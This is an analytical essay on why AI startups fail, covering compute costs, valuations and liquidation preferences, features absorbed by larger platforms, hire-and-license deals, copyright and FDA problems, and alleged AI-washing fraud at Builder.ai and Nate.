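A rich company can pay for a costly product for longer than a startup can, but it may not want to. OpenAI launched its video app Sora in September 2025 and at first let people make up to 30 short videos a day for free. A month later, as OpenAI began selling extra videos, Sora's head, Bill Peebles, wrote on X that the app's economics were "completely unsustainable". OpenAI withdrew Sora in March 2026.

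Free video costs a company much more to offer than free text. If a clip costs 50 cents to make, a user who makes five a day costs the company $75 a month. At half a cent per answer, a chatbot user would have to send 15,000 requests a month to cost as much. OpenAI could also use the same chips for products that more people pay for, so Sora would have had to do more than cover its costs to be worth keeping. Closing it ended one of OpenAI's many products, whereas Character.AI had only one.

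### Why a high valuation is hard to live up to

A startup can keep operating at a loss as long as investors cover it, but each funding round raises the revenue it needs for the next. Suppose a startup has $4 million in annual recurring revenue and raises a Series A at the median valuation of $80 million, or 20 times revenue. To reach the median Series B valuation of $191 million at the same multiple, it needs about $9.6 million in revenue. If investors become more cautious and pay only ten times revenue, it needs $19.1 million, nearly five times what it has now.

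The founders could have accepted a valuation of $40 million, which would have made the next funding round easier. But they would have had to sell twice as much of the company to raise the same money, and few founders choose that when another investor is offering a valuation of $80 million.

US startups now reach a $5 billion valuation in 80% less time than before but use 74% more capital to get there, according to PitchBook figures in *The cracks in venture are beginning to show* (Garfinkle, 2026). PitchBook's Emily Zheng points out that higher valuations make it harder to sell a company at a profit, and that AI is expensive to run. Airtable, which makes software for organising data, was worth $11.7 billion at its peak in 2021 and sold for $1.28 billion in 2026. Airtable predates the AI boom, but an AI startup that raises money at a similar multiple takes the same risk.

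A startup that fails to raise a round can cut its costs, but this often makes the next round harder to raise. Laying off salespeople slows growth, and limiting free use reduces the number of users. Good engineers may leave before the money runs out, as some did at Character.AI, and business customers hesitate to rely on a supplier that could shut down. The app builder Rocket.new is closing after a planned round of $40 million to $50 million fell through.

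An app with poor unit economics also has to spend part of any new funding on computing. A $10 million investment in an ordinary software company mostly pays for engineers and salespeople. At Character.AI, which spent $7 million a month on computing, the same amount would have covered about six weeks of computing costs.

### Who gets paid when a startup is sold

A startup that cannot raise more money may still find a buyer, but the founders might get nothing, because investors normally get their money back first. This right is called a liquidation preference. The usual 1× preference covers the amount the investors put in. In the most common version, investors take either the preference or their percentage of the sale price, whichever is worth more.

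Suppose investors have put $60 million into an AI startup and own 50% of it, while the founders own 30% and the staff own 20%. The startup has no debts to pay off before its shareholders receive anything. The table shows what the founders receive at different sale prices if the investors have a 1× preference ($60 million) or a 2× preference ($120 million).

| Sale price | Founders, 1× preference | Founders, 2× preference |
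|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0 | $0 |
| $70 million | $6 million | $0 |
| $120 million | $36 million | $0 |
| $200 million | $60 million | $48 million |

If the company sells for $70 million, investors with a 1× preference take their $60 million back, because their half of the price would be only $35 million. The founders and staff share the remaining $10 million, so the founders receive less than 9% of the price despite owning 30% of the company. If the company sells for $200 million instead, the investors do better by taking half.

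A startup often agrees to a 2× liquidation preference in a difficult round, accepting harsher terms to keep a high valuation. The press reports the valuation but rarely the terms. The founders may then turn down a $120 million offer that would have made them rich under ordinary terms, and keep spending while hoping for a better one. Buyers sometimes set money aside for founders and key staff, who would otherwise have no reason to agree to the sale or stay afterwards.

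### Do the economics of AI work?

In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, calls the company's bankruptcy one of the first signs of a bursting AI bubble. He argues that many AI companies have costs similar to Character.AI's, and that the biggest survive because they keep raising money or, like Google and Meta, can pay for AI out of advertising revenue.

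A company can look successful for years while investors pay its computing bill. Fast growth is poor evidence that a company can cover its costs, because one that sells a dollar's worth of computing for 80 cents can grow very quickly. Application startups may also be paying less than their use of a model costs, if the model's maker is covering the difference with its own investors' money. The startups' margins would shrink if that support ended.

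But Character.AI was an unusually hard case. Its users spent hours a day on the app, many were too young to have much money, and fewer than one in 40 paid. Other companion apps seem to have found more paying customers. Companion apps brought in $150 million in mobile revenue in the first quarter of 2026, an average of $50 million a month, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Character.AI never made more than $5.3 million a month from all sources, so most of that money went to its competitors. Those competitors may also be losing money, but people are evidently willing to pay for companion apps.

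Midjourney, which makes images from written descriptions, is a clearer counterexample. Its founder, David Holz, told *The Register* in 2022 that the company was already profitable, and it had taken no venture capital. It stopped offering free trials in 2023, and its subscriptions limit how much fast computing time each customer gets. Those two policies would remove the groups that lose money in the invented app at the start of this section and leave the ordinary subscribers.

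The value of a request also varies far more than its cost. An hour on Character.AI brought in about three-quarters of a cent. A programmer who costs an employer $150,000 a year costs about $75 an hour, so an AI tool that uses $5 of computing an hour is worth buying if it frees more than four minutes of that hour for other useful work. Selling to programmers doesn't guarantee a profit, since competitors can push the price down towards the cost of computing, but it leaves much more room for profit than offering two hours of free conversation a day.

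## Features absorbed by model makers and larger platforms

A startup's price is limited by what its customers can get elsewhere, and most of them already use software from Google, Microsoft or OpenAI. Suppose a startup charges $20 per employee per month for written meeting summaries, which it can sell because its customers' office software can only record meetings. A year later, the maker of that software adds summaries at no extra charge. The customers still want summaries but no longer need a separate company to provide them, so they don't renew their subscriptions with the startup.

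The free version can be worse and still win:

most a customer will pay = value of the startup's product − value of the free alternative

If the startup's summaries are worth $50 a month per employee and the free ones are worth $40, the startup's add only $10 of value. The startup would have to halve its price, while its computing costs stayed the same.

### How the gap closes

A startup can lose its place in four ways, and more than one can happen at once.

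| What changes | Example | Why it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| The general model improves | General models learned to make the fashion images that NeuroPixel sold | Customers can do the job without a specialist tool |
| A platform copies the feature | Google, Amazon and Spotify offered personal audio like Huxe's | The platform already has the users |
| A platform bundles the feature at no extra price | ChatGPT opened its web search to people without accounts | The startup competes with a price of zero |
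| The supplier changes its prices or access | Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models | The product becomes worse or more expensive to run |

An improved model also helps the startup, which can usually switch to it, but a cut in access does not. In June 2025, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude models for Windsurf, which made an AI code editor, and the startup had less than a week to find other ways of supplying them. OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf at the time, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

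Customers can also replace a product themselves. Williams (2026), in *Why are all the indie-friendly products dying at the same time?*, argues that an AI agent can now build, in minutes, features that once justified a $15 monthly subscription. Someone still has to maintain the result, so this threatens simple tools more than software that a whole company relies on.

### Relay

Relay connected the programs a business already used. For example, a signed contract could trigger the steps that set up the new customer's account, with AI doing some of the work and a person approving the rest. According to Сизов, Relay closed because OpenAI, Google and others had begun to build similar functions into their own products. But according to Pluga, a competitor that offered to take over the work of Relay's customers, Relay's announcement gave no reason.

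The terms of the closure suggest that Relay still had some money. According to Inbox Zero's *Relay.app Is Shutting Down* (2026), Relay told customers on July 16, 2026 that free accounts would close on August 15 and paid ones on September 14. It cancelled all subscriptions immediately, promised annual customers refunds for unused time, and gave paying customers two more months of free service, with extra capacity to help them move.

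Relay also had about 1,000 customers, according to Nico in *Another Agent Down*, an issue of the Failory newsletter, with a typical business paying $100 to $200 a month. If all 1,000 had paid that much, Relay would have earned $1.2 million to $2.4 million a year. Nine employees at $150,000 each would have cost $1.35 million, before computing costs. Relay may therefore have come close to covering its payroll, but its cheapest plan cost $19 a month, so its actual revenue could have been much lower. Either way, this was slow growth for a company that had launched five years earlier and raised about $8 million.

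Relay also had competitors besides OpenAI and Google. Inbox Zero, which sells an email assistant, recommends its own product for some of Relay's uses and three other automation services, Zapier, Make and n8n, for most of the rest. Nico blames the crowded market, the low price and the work of maintaining connections to more than 200 apps. Google has an advantage in maintaining the connection between Gmail and its own calendar because it controls both products.

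Relay's customers could export their workflows, but none of the recommended services could import them with one click, so customers who switched would have to rebuild each one. This kind of inconvenience can keep existing customers from leaving, but it doesn't attract new ones.

In 2015, Google bought Timeful, an earlier smart-calendar startup from Relay's founder, Jacob Bank, and put some of its features into Google Calendar and Gmail, according to 9to5Google's *Google hires former Gmail lead to be Chrome's new VP of Product*. After Relay, Bank and several colleagues joined Google's Chrome team. He called the move "an ideal opportunity" to bring his experience to many more people, in a LinkedIn post quoted in The Stack's *Relay shuts up shop as CEO heads to AI-ify Chrome* (2026). He announced the job weeks after telling customers that Relay was closing, but the timing does not show whether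 the prospect of the job influenced his decision to close the company.

### Phind

Phind began as a search engine for programmers. It combined web search with AI models that answered questions about code, which was especially useful when general chatbots could not search the web. 象先志 notes that by February 2025, anyone in the regions ChatGPT served could use its search without an account. Phind then had to persuade people to use a separate service for something they could get free from a chatbot they already knew.

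Phind responded by launching Phind 3 on December 3, 2025, which answered questions from the general public with small interactive web pages. In *Launch HN*, the launch post on Hacker News, rushingcreek gave the example of a search for a one-bedroom apartment in New York that produced a page for exploring the options. Phind also said that ChatGPT's apps could not show flight options priced in both cash and air miles. The Expedia app inside ChatGPT could show only cash fares, whereas Phind 3 could write the code for a suitable display on the spot.

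That was a real advantage, but in this example OpenAI or Expedia could have eliminated it with an update. Google was also working on the general idea, and within two weeks of Phind's launch it had introduced Disco, a browser that generates simple apps from the websites a person has open (Evans (2025)).

Phind closed on January 16, 2026. Existing users could then only export their data, which Phind deleted two weeks later. ToolDirectory.AI's entry *Phind* (2026) explains that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had absorbed web search and coding help, leaving little to distinguish a separate service.

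This is a plausible account of Phind's market, but it does not explain the timing. According to the same entry, Phind had raised $10 million just over a month before it closed. ChatGPT's search had been open to everyone for about ten months by then, so investors must have known about it. Y Combinator's *Phind* lists a team of four. At $150,000 a year each, $10 million would have paid them for more than 16 years, though computing costs would have shortened that considerably. Unless the investment had been agreed much earlier or never fully arrived, Phind probably closed because its founders no longer liked its prospects, not because it ran out of money. One of them, Michael Royzen, went on to start a hedge fund that uses AI to choose and make its trades, according to Y Combinator's *Standard Signal*.

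### Huxe and Ollie

Huxe turned a person's email, calendar and interests into a daily audio briefing. Three former members of the team behind Google's document-study tool, NotebookLM, founded it in late 2024, and it raised about $4.6 million (AI Engineer). In its closing notice, Huxe (2026) gave no reason for shutting down. It said that the app would leave the app stores on May 21 and stop working on May 28, and that all user data would be deleted the next day.

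In *Turned Into A Feature*, Nico (2026) blames Huxe's closure on similar features from Google, Amazon and Spotify, and claims that Huxe closed in the week that Spotify "copied" its idea. Spotify did announce its Personal Podcasts that week, but a newly announced feature cannot have taken many of Huxe's users, though the founders may have seen it coming. Huxe's idea had itself begun as a platform's feature, since NotebookLM could already turn documents into podcast-like conversations when Huxe's founders left Google.

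Google also had an advantage in trust. A briefing on someone's day requires access to their inbox, and Google already stores Gmail users' email. Huxe had to ask for that access from people who had only recently heard of the company. Nico adds that some users worried about missing an important message and checked their inboxes anyway, which removed much of the benefit. Since the app was free, Huxe also had little evidence to show investors that people would pay.

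The clearest statement from a company came from the maker of Ollie, the family assistant that closed in November. Its chief executive, Bill Lennon, blamed competition and named two rival assistants, Muse and Instinct, which Chen describes as better funded. Ollie seems to have lost to competing assistants, so its closure is weaker evidence that platforms absorb startups' features.

Families used Ollie through ordinary text messages, without installing anything, which made it as easy to abandon as to try. Ollie promoted privacy as its main distinction, promising never to sell its users' data or train models on it. Privacy may have been hard to charge for, because a family can see immediately whether an assistant has booked a dentist appointment but can't see what the company does with the data.

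Large companies also absorb their own separate products. OpenAI moved the abilities of Operator, an agent that used websites on a person's behalf, into ChatGPT. Notion closed its email program after finding that agents let more than half of its users manage their email without opening the inbox.

### Symbolics and the Lisp machines

An earlier group of AI companies made their own technology but still lost their market to general-purpose products. Around 1980, people from MIT's AI laboratory founded Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. to sell computers designed for Lisp, then the main programming language of AI research.

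Lisp programs were slow on ordinary computers partly because the computer had to check, while the program ran, whether each piece of data was a number, a list or something else. Lisp machines had circuits that made these checks at the same time as the calculation. They also came with excellent programming tools. A machine cost tens of thousands of dollars, and often more than $100,000.

By the late 1980s, Sun Microsystems and others were selling workstations with standard processors for much less than specialised Lisp machines, and companies such as Lucid sold versions of Lisp that ran well on these workstations. Lisp machines kept some advantages, but many customers no longer needed specialised hardware.

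Symbolics had trouble keeping up with makers of standard chips because it sold so few computers. If a new processor costs $20 million to design, a company that sells 2,000 machines has to recover $10,000 from each, while one that sells a million chips has to recover only $20 from each. Makers of standard chips could therefore afford to improve them more often, and Lisp ran faster on each new generation without anyone redesigning the language.

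Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics did in 1993. Workstations were one cause. In addition, demand for expert systems had disappointed suppliers, military research budgets had shrunk, and Symbolics had made expensive property commitments. But Daniel Weinreb, a founder of Symbolics, later wrote that the company had been slow to admit how much of its advantage it had lost.

Symbolics designed its own processors, operating system and programming tools, but this did not protect it once a general product was good enough. Many investors advise AI startups to build their own technology instead of relying on a supplier.

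### Hire-and-license deals

Sometimes a larger company hires a startup's people and licenses its technology instead of absorbing its feature, as Google did with Character.AI. The payments below are as reported at the time.

| | Inflection | Adept | Windsurf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Pi, a conversational chatbot | Agents that operated office software | An AI code editor |
| Date of deal | March 2024 | June 2024 | July 2025 |
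| Who hired the leaders | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
| Reported payment | About $650 million | About $330 million | About $2.4 billion |
| Who moved | Two of the three founders and most of the staff | The chief executive, other founders and most of the staff | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 others |
| What remained | Pi and a small company that turned to business customers | A small team working on agents for businesses | The editor, its customers and most of the staff |

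These deals are quicker than acquisitions because the buyer does not take over the whole company and may avoid a long merger review. But Britain's competition authority reviewed Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team as a merger before clearing it in September 2024.

The investors generally did better than they would have in a closure. Inflection's investors reportedly received slightly more than they had put in. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, so Microsoft's $650 million cannot have covered this alone, and the company presumably still had money of its own. Adept's investors reportedly roughly broke even. Windsurf's investors did best, because they had put in less than $250 million and reportedly received about half of Google's payment. Most of the rest went to the people Google hired.

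OpenAI had been expected to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but the deal collapsed and Google hired Windsurf's leaders on a Friday. The following Monday, the coding company Cognition agreed to buy the rest of the company and promised every employee a share of the proceeds. Three weeks later, it dismissed about 30 of them and offered the others money to leave. Customers kept access to the product, and Cognition raised another $1 billion in 2026.

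Inflection and Adept trained their own models, which was expensive. Adept said when it announced its deal that continuing as planned would have required raising a lot of money. Microsoft and Amazon could pay for such models with money from their other businesses. Windsurf relied heavily on other companies' models, yet its deal was worth far more than the other two. Its reported annual recurring revenue of about $82 million made it valuable to its suppliers' competitors as well as its customers.

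### Can a wrapper last?

In a 2024 podcast interview, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company would "steamroll" startups that assumed its models would stop improving. He advised founders to build products that would benefit from better models. The advice serves OpenAI, which wants companies to build on its technology, but it is also a useful test of a startup's prospects, because a product that mainly corrects a model's mistakes becomes less necessary as models improve.

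Cursor is some evidence against the stronger claim that no wrapper can last. The AI code editor grew while relying on models from companies such as Anthropic, which then launched a direct competitor, Claude Code. According to 象先志, Claude Code reached annualised revenue of $130 million soon after its release and passed $1 billion about half a year later.

Cursor grew quickly even though one of its main suppliers was selling a rival product. 象先志 reports that its annual recurring revenue was more than $500 million in June 2025, and cites a Bloomberg report that its annualised revenue had passed $2 billion by February 2026, a roughly fourfold increase in eight months. Demand for AI coding tools was growing fast enough to support both products, which was less true of AI search once it was available for free.

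象先志 attributes Cursor's survival to having its own model and selling to companies. Cursor made the model by further training Kimi K2.5, which its Chinese developer had released for others to adapt. Cursor could use it for some requests instead of buying every answer from Anthropic or OpenAI. Companies accounted for 60% of Cursor's revenue by early 2026. They pay more per user than individuals do, leave less often, and care about security and the ability to work in teams.

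Chen argues that cheap, capable models make it harder for a small assistant like Ollie to remain different from its rivals. Such models also gave Cursor an alternative to its suppliers. A company needs enough customers and skilled staff to use such an alternative, and many wrappers close before they have either.

Cursor also had to limit what it spent on serving its users. In June 2025 it changed its $20 monthly plan to include $20 worth of use of the most advanced models, at the prices their makers charged, because the hardest requests could cost ten times as much as simple ones. Cursor's revenue figures do not show whether it is profitable.

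It is more useful to compare what companies had when their suppliers began to compete with them than to argue about which ones count as wrappers. Cursor already had a large group of paying customers who spent their working day in its editor, while Huxe had a free app that people might open once in the morning. Someone who believes that wrappers always fail can say that Cursor stopped being one when it trained its own model, but relabeling every survivor this way would make the claim impossible to disprove.

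AI search companies have looked for similar protection. Drecksler (2026) reports that You.com has shifted from consumer search to business customers, although this puts it in more direct competition with OpenAI. Perplexity, which began as a challenger to Google (Kahn, 2025), has also expanded beyond search, and by July 2026 Inbox Zero was reviewing it as an email assistant.

象先志 recommends specialised industries as safer ground because large technology companies are less likely to reach them, but one of the examples suggests otherwise. A small maker of electrical connectors had turned down an AI inspection system that a supplier priced at 800,000 yuan. In 2025 it got one based on an adapted general model for 200,000 yuan and had it working in two weeks. The factory and whoever adapted the model benefited, but the specialist who had quoted 800,000 yuan now had a competitor charging a quarter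 of the price.

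## Lawsuits, regulation and false claims

Law and medicine are specialised fields of the kind 象先志 recommends to startups, but they have established companies willing to sue and regulators who decide which products may go on sale. Legal or regulatory problems affected 8% of the startups (about eight) in CB Insights' 2014 tally of post-mortems and 18% (about 20) in its 2021 tally. Part of the rise may come from a broader label, since the 2014 label mentioned only legal challenges.

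### ROSS Intelligence

ROSS Intelligence sold a search engine that answered lawyers' plain-language questions with relevant passages from about ten million judicial opinions. Anyone may copy an American court's opinions, but ROSS also needed examples to teach its software which passages answer which questions. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, a federal appeals court opinion by Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), describes how ROSS got them. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The people drafting the questions used thousands of headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. A headnote is an editor's short summary of one point of law in an opinion.

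Thomson Reuters sued for copyright infringement in May 2020.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | Thomson Reuters sues ROSS |
| December 2020 | ROSS announces that it will close |
| January 31, 2021 | ROSS stops operating |
| September 2023 | The trial judge leaves most of the dispute for a jury |
| February 11, 2025 | The same judge rules for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes |
| September 29, 2026 | The appeals court upholds that ruling |
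| November 2026 | ROSS asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

ROSS had been closed for four years when a judge first ruled, in February 2025, that it had infringed copyright. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not*, the decision was the first by any US court on whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission.

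Legal fees shorten a startup's runway like any other cost. If the startup with $4.1 million in the first section's example also paid lawyers $100,000 a month, its runway would fall from 20.5 months to 13.7. The ROSS case took 57 months to reach the February 2025 ruling. At that rate, the lawyers would have cost $5.7 million, more than the example startup had raised. The same bill would be less than 0.1% of a year's revenue for Thomson Reuters, which takes in more than $7 billion a year.

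When ROSS announced its closure, it said the lawsuit had kept it from raising money or finding a buyer. Being unable to do either may have hurt ROSS more than the legal fees did, as later happened at Character.AI.

But ROSS probably needed money soon anyway. Its last large funding round, of $8.7 million, was in October 2017, 31 months before Thomson Reuters sued. There was a market for AI legal research, since Thomson Reuters itself paid $650 million in 2023 for Casetext, another startup in the field. But much of Casetext's appeal was an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which did not exist when ROSS closed, so ROSS might not have sold for as much even without a lawsuit.

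Both courts also found that the lawsuit had merit. ROSS's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memos' questions, and the trial judge compared them one by one before ruling on 2,243. Montgomery-Reeves stresses that ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw, advertised against it and used its material for a highly similar purpose. Basing questions on the headnotes may not have saved much money. If writing each question from scratch had taken ten minutes longer, at $30 an hour, all 25,000 would have cost an extra $125,000.

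The ruling does not ban all training of AI on copyrighted work. ROSS's software returned passages from existing opinions and generated no new text, and the appeals court called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case". A startup that trains on the work of the company it hopes to replace has more reason to worry than one whose product serves another purpose.

ROSS is still fighting its copyright case. In October it asked for more time to seek a rehearing, calling the case the first of its kind to reach an appeals court (PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026)). It has since argued that the three judges "asked the wrong question" at every step, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Even if ROSS wins, it will be too late to save the business. A richer defendant can survive a copyright case. Anthropic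 agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and kept growing.

### Woebot

Woebot was a chatbot that guided people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps patients notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. It launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, and its maker, Woebot Health, shut down the app on June 30, 2025 (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025).

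Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the therapy chatbot's shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States (Aguilar, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, 2025). She also said that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it (STAT, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*, 2025).

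The FDA's requirements depend largely on what a company claims its software can do. A company can usually sell an app for relaxation without review. If it claims that the app treats depression, the app is a medical device, and the company normally has to show that it is safe and effective before selling it. Woebot Health's existing products were in the unreviewed group. The Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* states that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved the versions for adults, adolescents and new mothers.

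The company also wanted to sell WB001, a treatment for postpartum depression. In 2021 the FDA named it a "breakthrough device", a status that gives a company more contact with reviewers and priority review, but the treatment still needed FDA approval.

Woebot originally chose its replies from text people had written in advance, so a reviewer could in principle read everything it might say. A large language model writes a new reply each time, so testers can check only a sample. Woebot Health's own staff ran a randomised trial of a generative version, which Campellone, Flom and colleagues describe in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*.

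If a medical chatbot's trials and review take three years and better models come out every six months, its model will be about six generations old when it goes on sale. The FDA lets makers of AI devices include some future changes in their original application, but replacing scripted replies with generated ones changes most of what reviewers need to examine. General chatbots don't face this wait because their makers don't sell them as treatments, although many people use them to talk about anxiety.

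Darcy's explanation is plausible, but another company did meet the FDA's requirements. In 2024 the agency cleared its app for postpartum depression, MamaLift Plus, which offers a set programme of lessons and exercises. Approval might not have saved Woebot. Pear Therapeutics had three FDA-authorised apps, for addiction and insomnia, and went bankrupt in 2023 after insurers were reluctant to pay for them. Woebot Health, which had raised more than $100 million, would have needed to persuade the same insurers.

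Slow approval can also protect patients. Joe Braidwood launched Yara, an AI therapy service, in 2024 and closed it the following year because he had decided it was too dangerous (Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*). No regulator forced him to. If he was right, a rule that delayed such products would have prevented harm as well as ending some startups.

### Builder.ai

Builder.ai sold custom apps to businesses that had no programmers. Customers told an AI assistant called Natasha what they wanted, and it suggested features and a price. Human developers then did much of the building. The London company, founded in 2016 as Engineer.ai, raised about $450 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund before it collapsed in May 2025.

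The evidence that Builder.ai inflated its sales is much better than the evidence that 700 engineers in India pretended to be its AI, though popular accounts usually make both claims.

Builder.ai replaced its chief executive in February 2025, and the new management revised the company's sales figures. Bloomberg reported that it lowered the 2023 figure from $180 million to about $45 million, and the 2024 figure from $220 million to about $55 million. Viola Credit, a lender, then seized $37 million from the company's accounts, leaving about $5 million. Builder.ai soon began insolvency proceedings.

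The revisions show that the old figures were wrong, but not that anyone lied. Bloomberg also reported a more serious allegation, based on documents and unnamed sources, that Builder.ai and VerSe Innovation, an Indian media company, had billed each other similar amounts for years, often for services that neither provided. If two companies each bill the other $10 million, both can report $10 million in extra sales although neither has gained any money. VerSe denied the allegation.

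In 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Builder.ai exaggerated its use of AI and relied mostly on human programmers. After the company collapsed, a social media post turned this into a claim that 700 people had posed as a chatbot, and news sites around the world repeated it. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, then interviewed former Builder.ai engineers. They said that a small team had built real AI tools using other companies' models, and that hundreds of outside developers had separately written customers' apps.

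The former employees' account fits the product better than the viral post's claim that people impersonated the software. People could not have typed Natasha's replies within seconds, and customers who waited months for an app could reasonably assume that programmers were working on it. The former employees may want to protect their reputations, but the post offered no evidence of impersonation. Builder.ai seems to have had some real automation and exaggerated how much it could do.

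### Nate

US prosecutors accuse Albert Saniger, who founded the shopping app Nate in 2018, of defrauding investors. Nate promised to let people buy from any online shop with a single tap, while AI chose the size, entered the payment details and confirmed the order. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the company's real automation rate was "effectively zero". According to the indictment, hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

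Prosecutors say Saniger told employees to keep the automation rate secret, restricted access to the dashboard that showed it and called the figures a trade secret. In late 2021, before the holiday shopping season, he allegedly had engineers build simple bots of the kind he had told investors Nate did not use. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has filed a separate civil case, which alleges that Saniger had engineers stand by to complete test purchases during demonstrations, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). *The First Real Test*, a memo by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, adds that he allegedly claimed a success rate of 93% to 97% and gave investors' orders priority.

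Those are all allegations, and Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025. The court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain (MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025)). He faces one criminal count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. Quinn Emanuel reports that pretrial motions were due in September 2026 and that the court had set a status conference for November 5. The SEC's case has moved more slowly because the agency had to serve him with papers in Spain.

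Sources disagree about when Nate closed. BitPinas' *US DOJ Says “AI” Shopping App Was Run by Humans* gives January 2023, while Quinn Emanuel places the collapse a year after a critical June 2022 news article. Both put it long before the charges, so prosecution did not end the company.

### From exaggeration to fraud

Using people to do part of an AI product's work is legal and often sensible. Relay, for example, openly let a person approve its AI's actions. A company gets into legal trouble when it tells investors that no people are involved, or gives them a number it knows to be false. The table shows how US authorities have treated several such claims.

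| Company | Claim | What the authorities said | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate | AI completed purchases without human help | Contractors completed them | Founder pleaded not guilty |
| Presto Automation | AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | Settlement, no fine |
| Kubient | Its AI prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than rivals | It had analysed no actual data | Chief executive went to prison in a related accounting case |
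| Delphia | AI predicted which companies would succeed | It lacked the abilities it advertised | $225,000 penalty, no admission |

The SEC treated Presto's conduct as negligent and settled with the company only four months before the Nate case. *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, interprets the contrast as a sign that prosecutors are growing more confident in AI cases. The allegations also differ, because prosecutors say Saniger knew the truth and hid it. Quinn Emanuel describes his case as the first about AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement, so a verdict would give companies a clearer idea of the limits on such claims.

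### Did fraud cause these failures?

Prosecutors say Saniger bought AI technology for Nate from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it could never complete purchases consistently. If the charges are accurate, the deception was a response to this failure. A 2022 report by *The Information*, quoted by Gizmodo, said automating purchases was hard because the software had to find the right buttons on each shop's pages without the site blocking it.

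Hiding the problem would also have made it more expensive. Suppose a shopping app earns 30 cents per order. If software processes an order for 2 cents, the app makes 28 cents. If a contractor earning $6 an hour spends five minutes on it, the labor costs 50 cents and the app loses 20. At 10,000 manual orders a month, the loss is only $2,000, which is easy to cover with investors' money. At a million a month, it is $200,000. Investors who believe the app is automated will push it to grow, which increases the loss.

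If Nate had been honest, it would probably have closed earlier and lost less. Or it might have raised enough to keep working on the problem, though on worse terms than an app with a 97% success rate could get. Today's AI agents can operate unfamiliar websites, so Nate's product may have been too early, as Kite's was.

The case of Builder.ai is less clear. It had real customers and $55 million in yearly sales, and it might have survived with fewer staff and a lower valuation. By inflating its figures, it was able to spend and borrow more than the real business could support. When the figures were corrected, the lender took the company's cash, leaving it no time to shrink. The misstatement was therefore closer to a cause of the failure, though Builder.ai was presumably losing money before the correction.

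Misuse of a company's money can cause a failure more directly, because it leaves less to pay staff, however good the product is. In June 2026 an Australian court sentenced David Fairfull, founder of the failed AI marketing startup Metigy, to nine years in prison. Thomsen (2026), in *Metigy founder David Fairfull sentenced to nine years for fraud*, reports that Fairfull was convicted of misleading investors and of dishonestly using his position for personal gain.

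False claims can also harm honest competitors. A rival that truthfully told investors it could automate 40% of purchases would have looked far behind a company claiming 93%.

### Why fraud gets so much attention

Fraud probably accounts for a much smaller share of AI startup failures than the news suggests. Quinn Emanuel's survey of AI enforcement since March 2024 mentions fewer than ten cases, and some involve companies that were not startups. Carta counted 966 startup closures in 2024 alone. AI companies made up 17.7% of SimpleClosure's closures that year. If the same share applies to Carta's count, about 170 of those startups were AI companies.

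Reporters have much more to write about in a fraud case than in an ordinary closure, and most small AI tools disappear without a single article. Nate made news with the 2022 exposé, the charges in April 2025 and the plea that December, and a trial would bring more coverage. The indictment also included details that founders rarely volunteer, such as the secret dashboard. Builder.ai also had famous investors and a story about fake AI that fitted into a headline.

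However, the number of prosecutions is a poor measure of how common fraud is. Authorities have limited staff and tend to pursue cases with large losses and written evidence. A founder who exaggerated an automation rate to raise $500,000 and then closed quietly may never be investigated, and the investors may not want to disclose that they believed the claim.

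## What post-mortems can and cannot show

The record is incomplete because many founders close a company without explaining why, and some investors keep quiet about fraud. Founders who do explain a failure rely on memory and leave out whatever might cause trouble. Journalists, investors and makers of lists then shorten the story, often to a single cause, before it becomes advice.

### Who writes a post-mortem

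Founders need a reason to publish an account of their failure. If they plan to start another company, the account can show investors what they learned. If they have taken an ordinary job, they gain little from publishing, and if they face a lawsuit, a lawyer will probably tell them to say nothing. Most small AI tools seem to close without a public explanation.

The press also tends to interview founders who have since done well. Business Insider's *Founders and investors whose startups died reveal the traps* draws on Henry Ward, whose investment-tools startup Secondsight failed when he could not raise a seed round, and Brian Scordato, who founded three startups that no longer operate. Ward now runs Carta, and Scordato runs a programme for new founders. Both are much easier for a reporter to find than a founder who lost her savings and left the industry, and her failure may have had different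 causes.

### What founders remember

Founders who write about a failure rely partly on memory. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was, can distort that memory.

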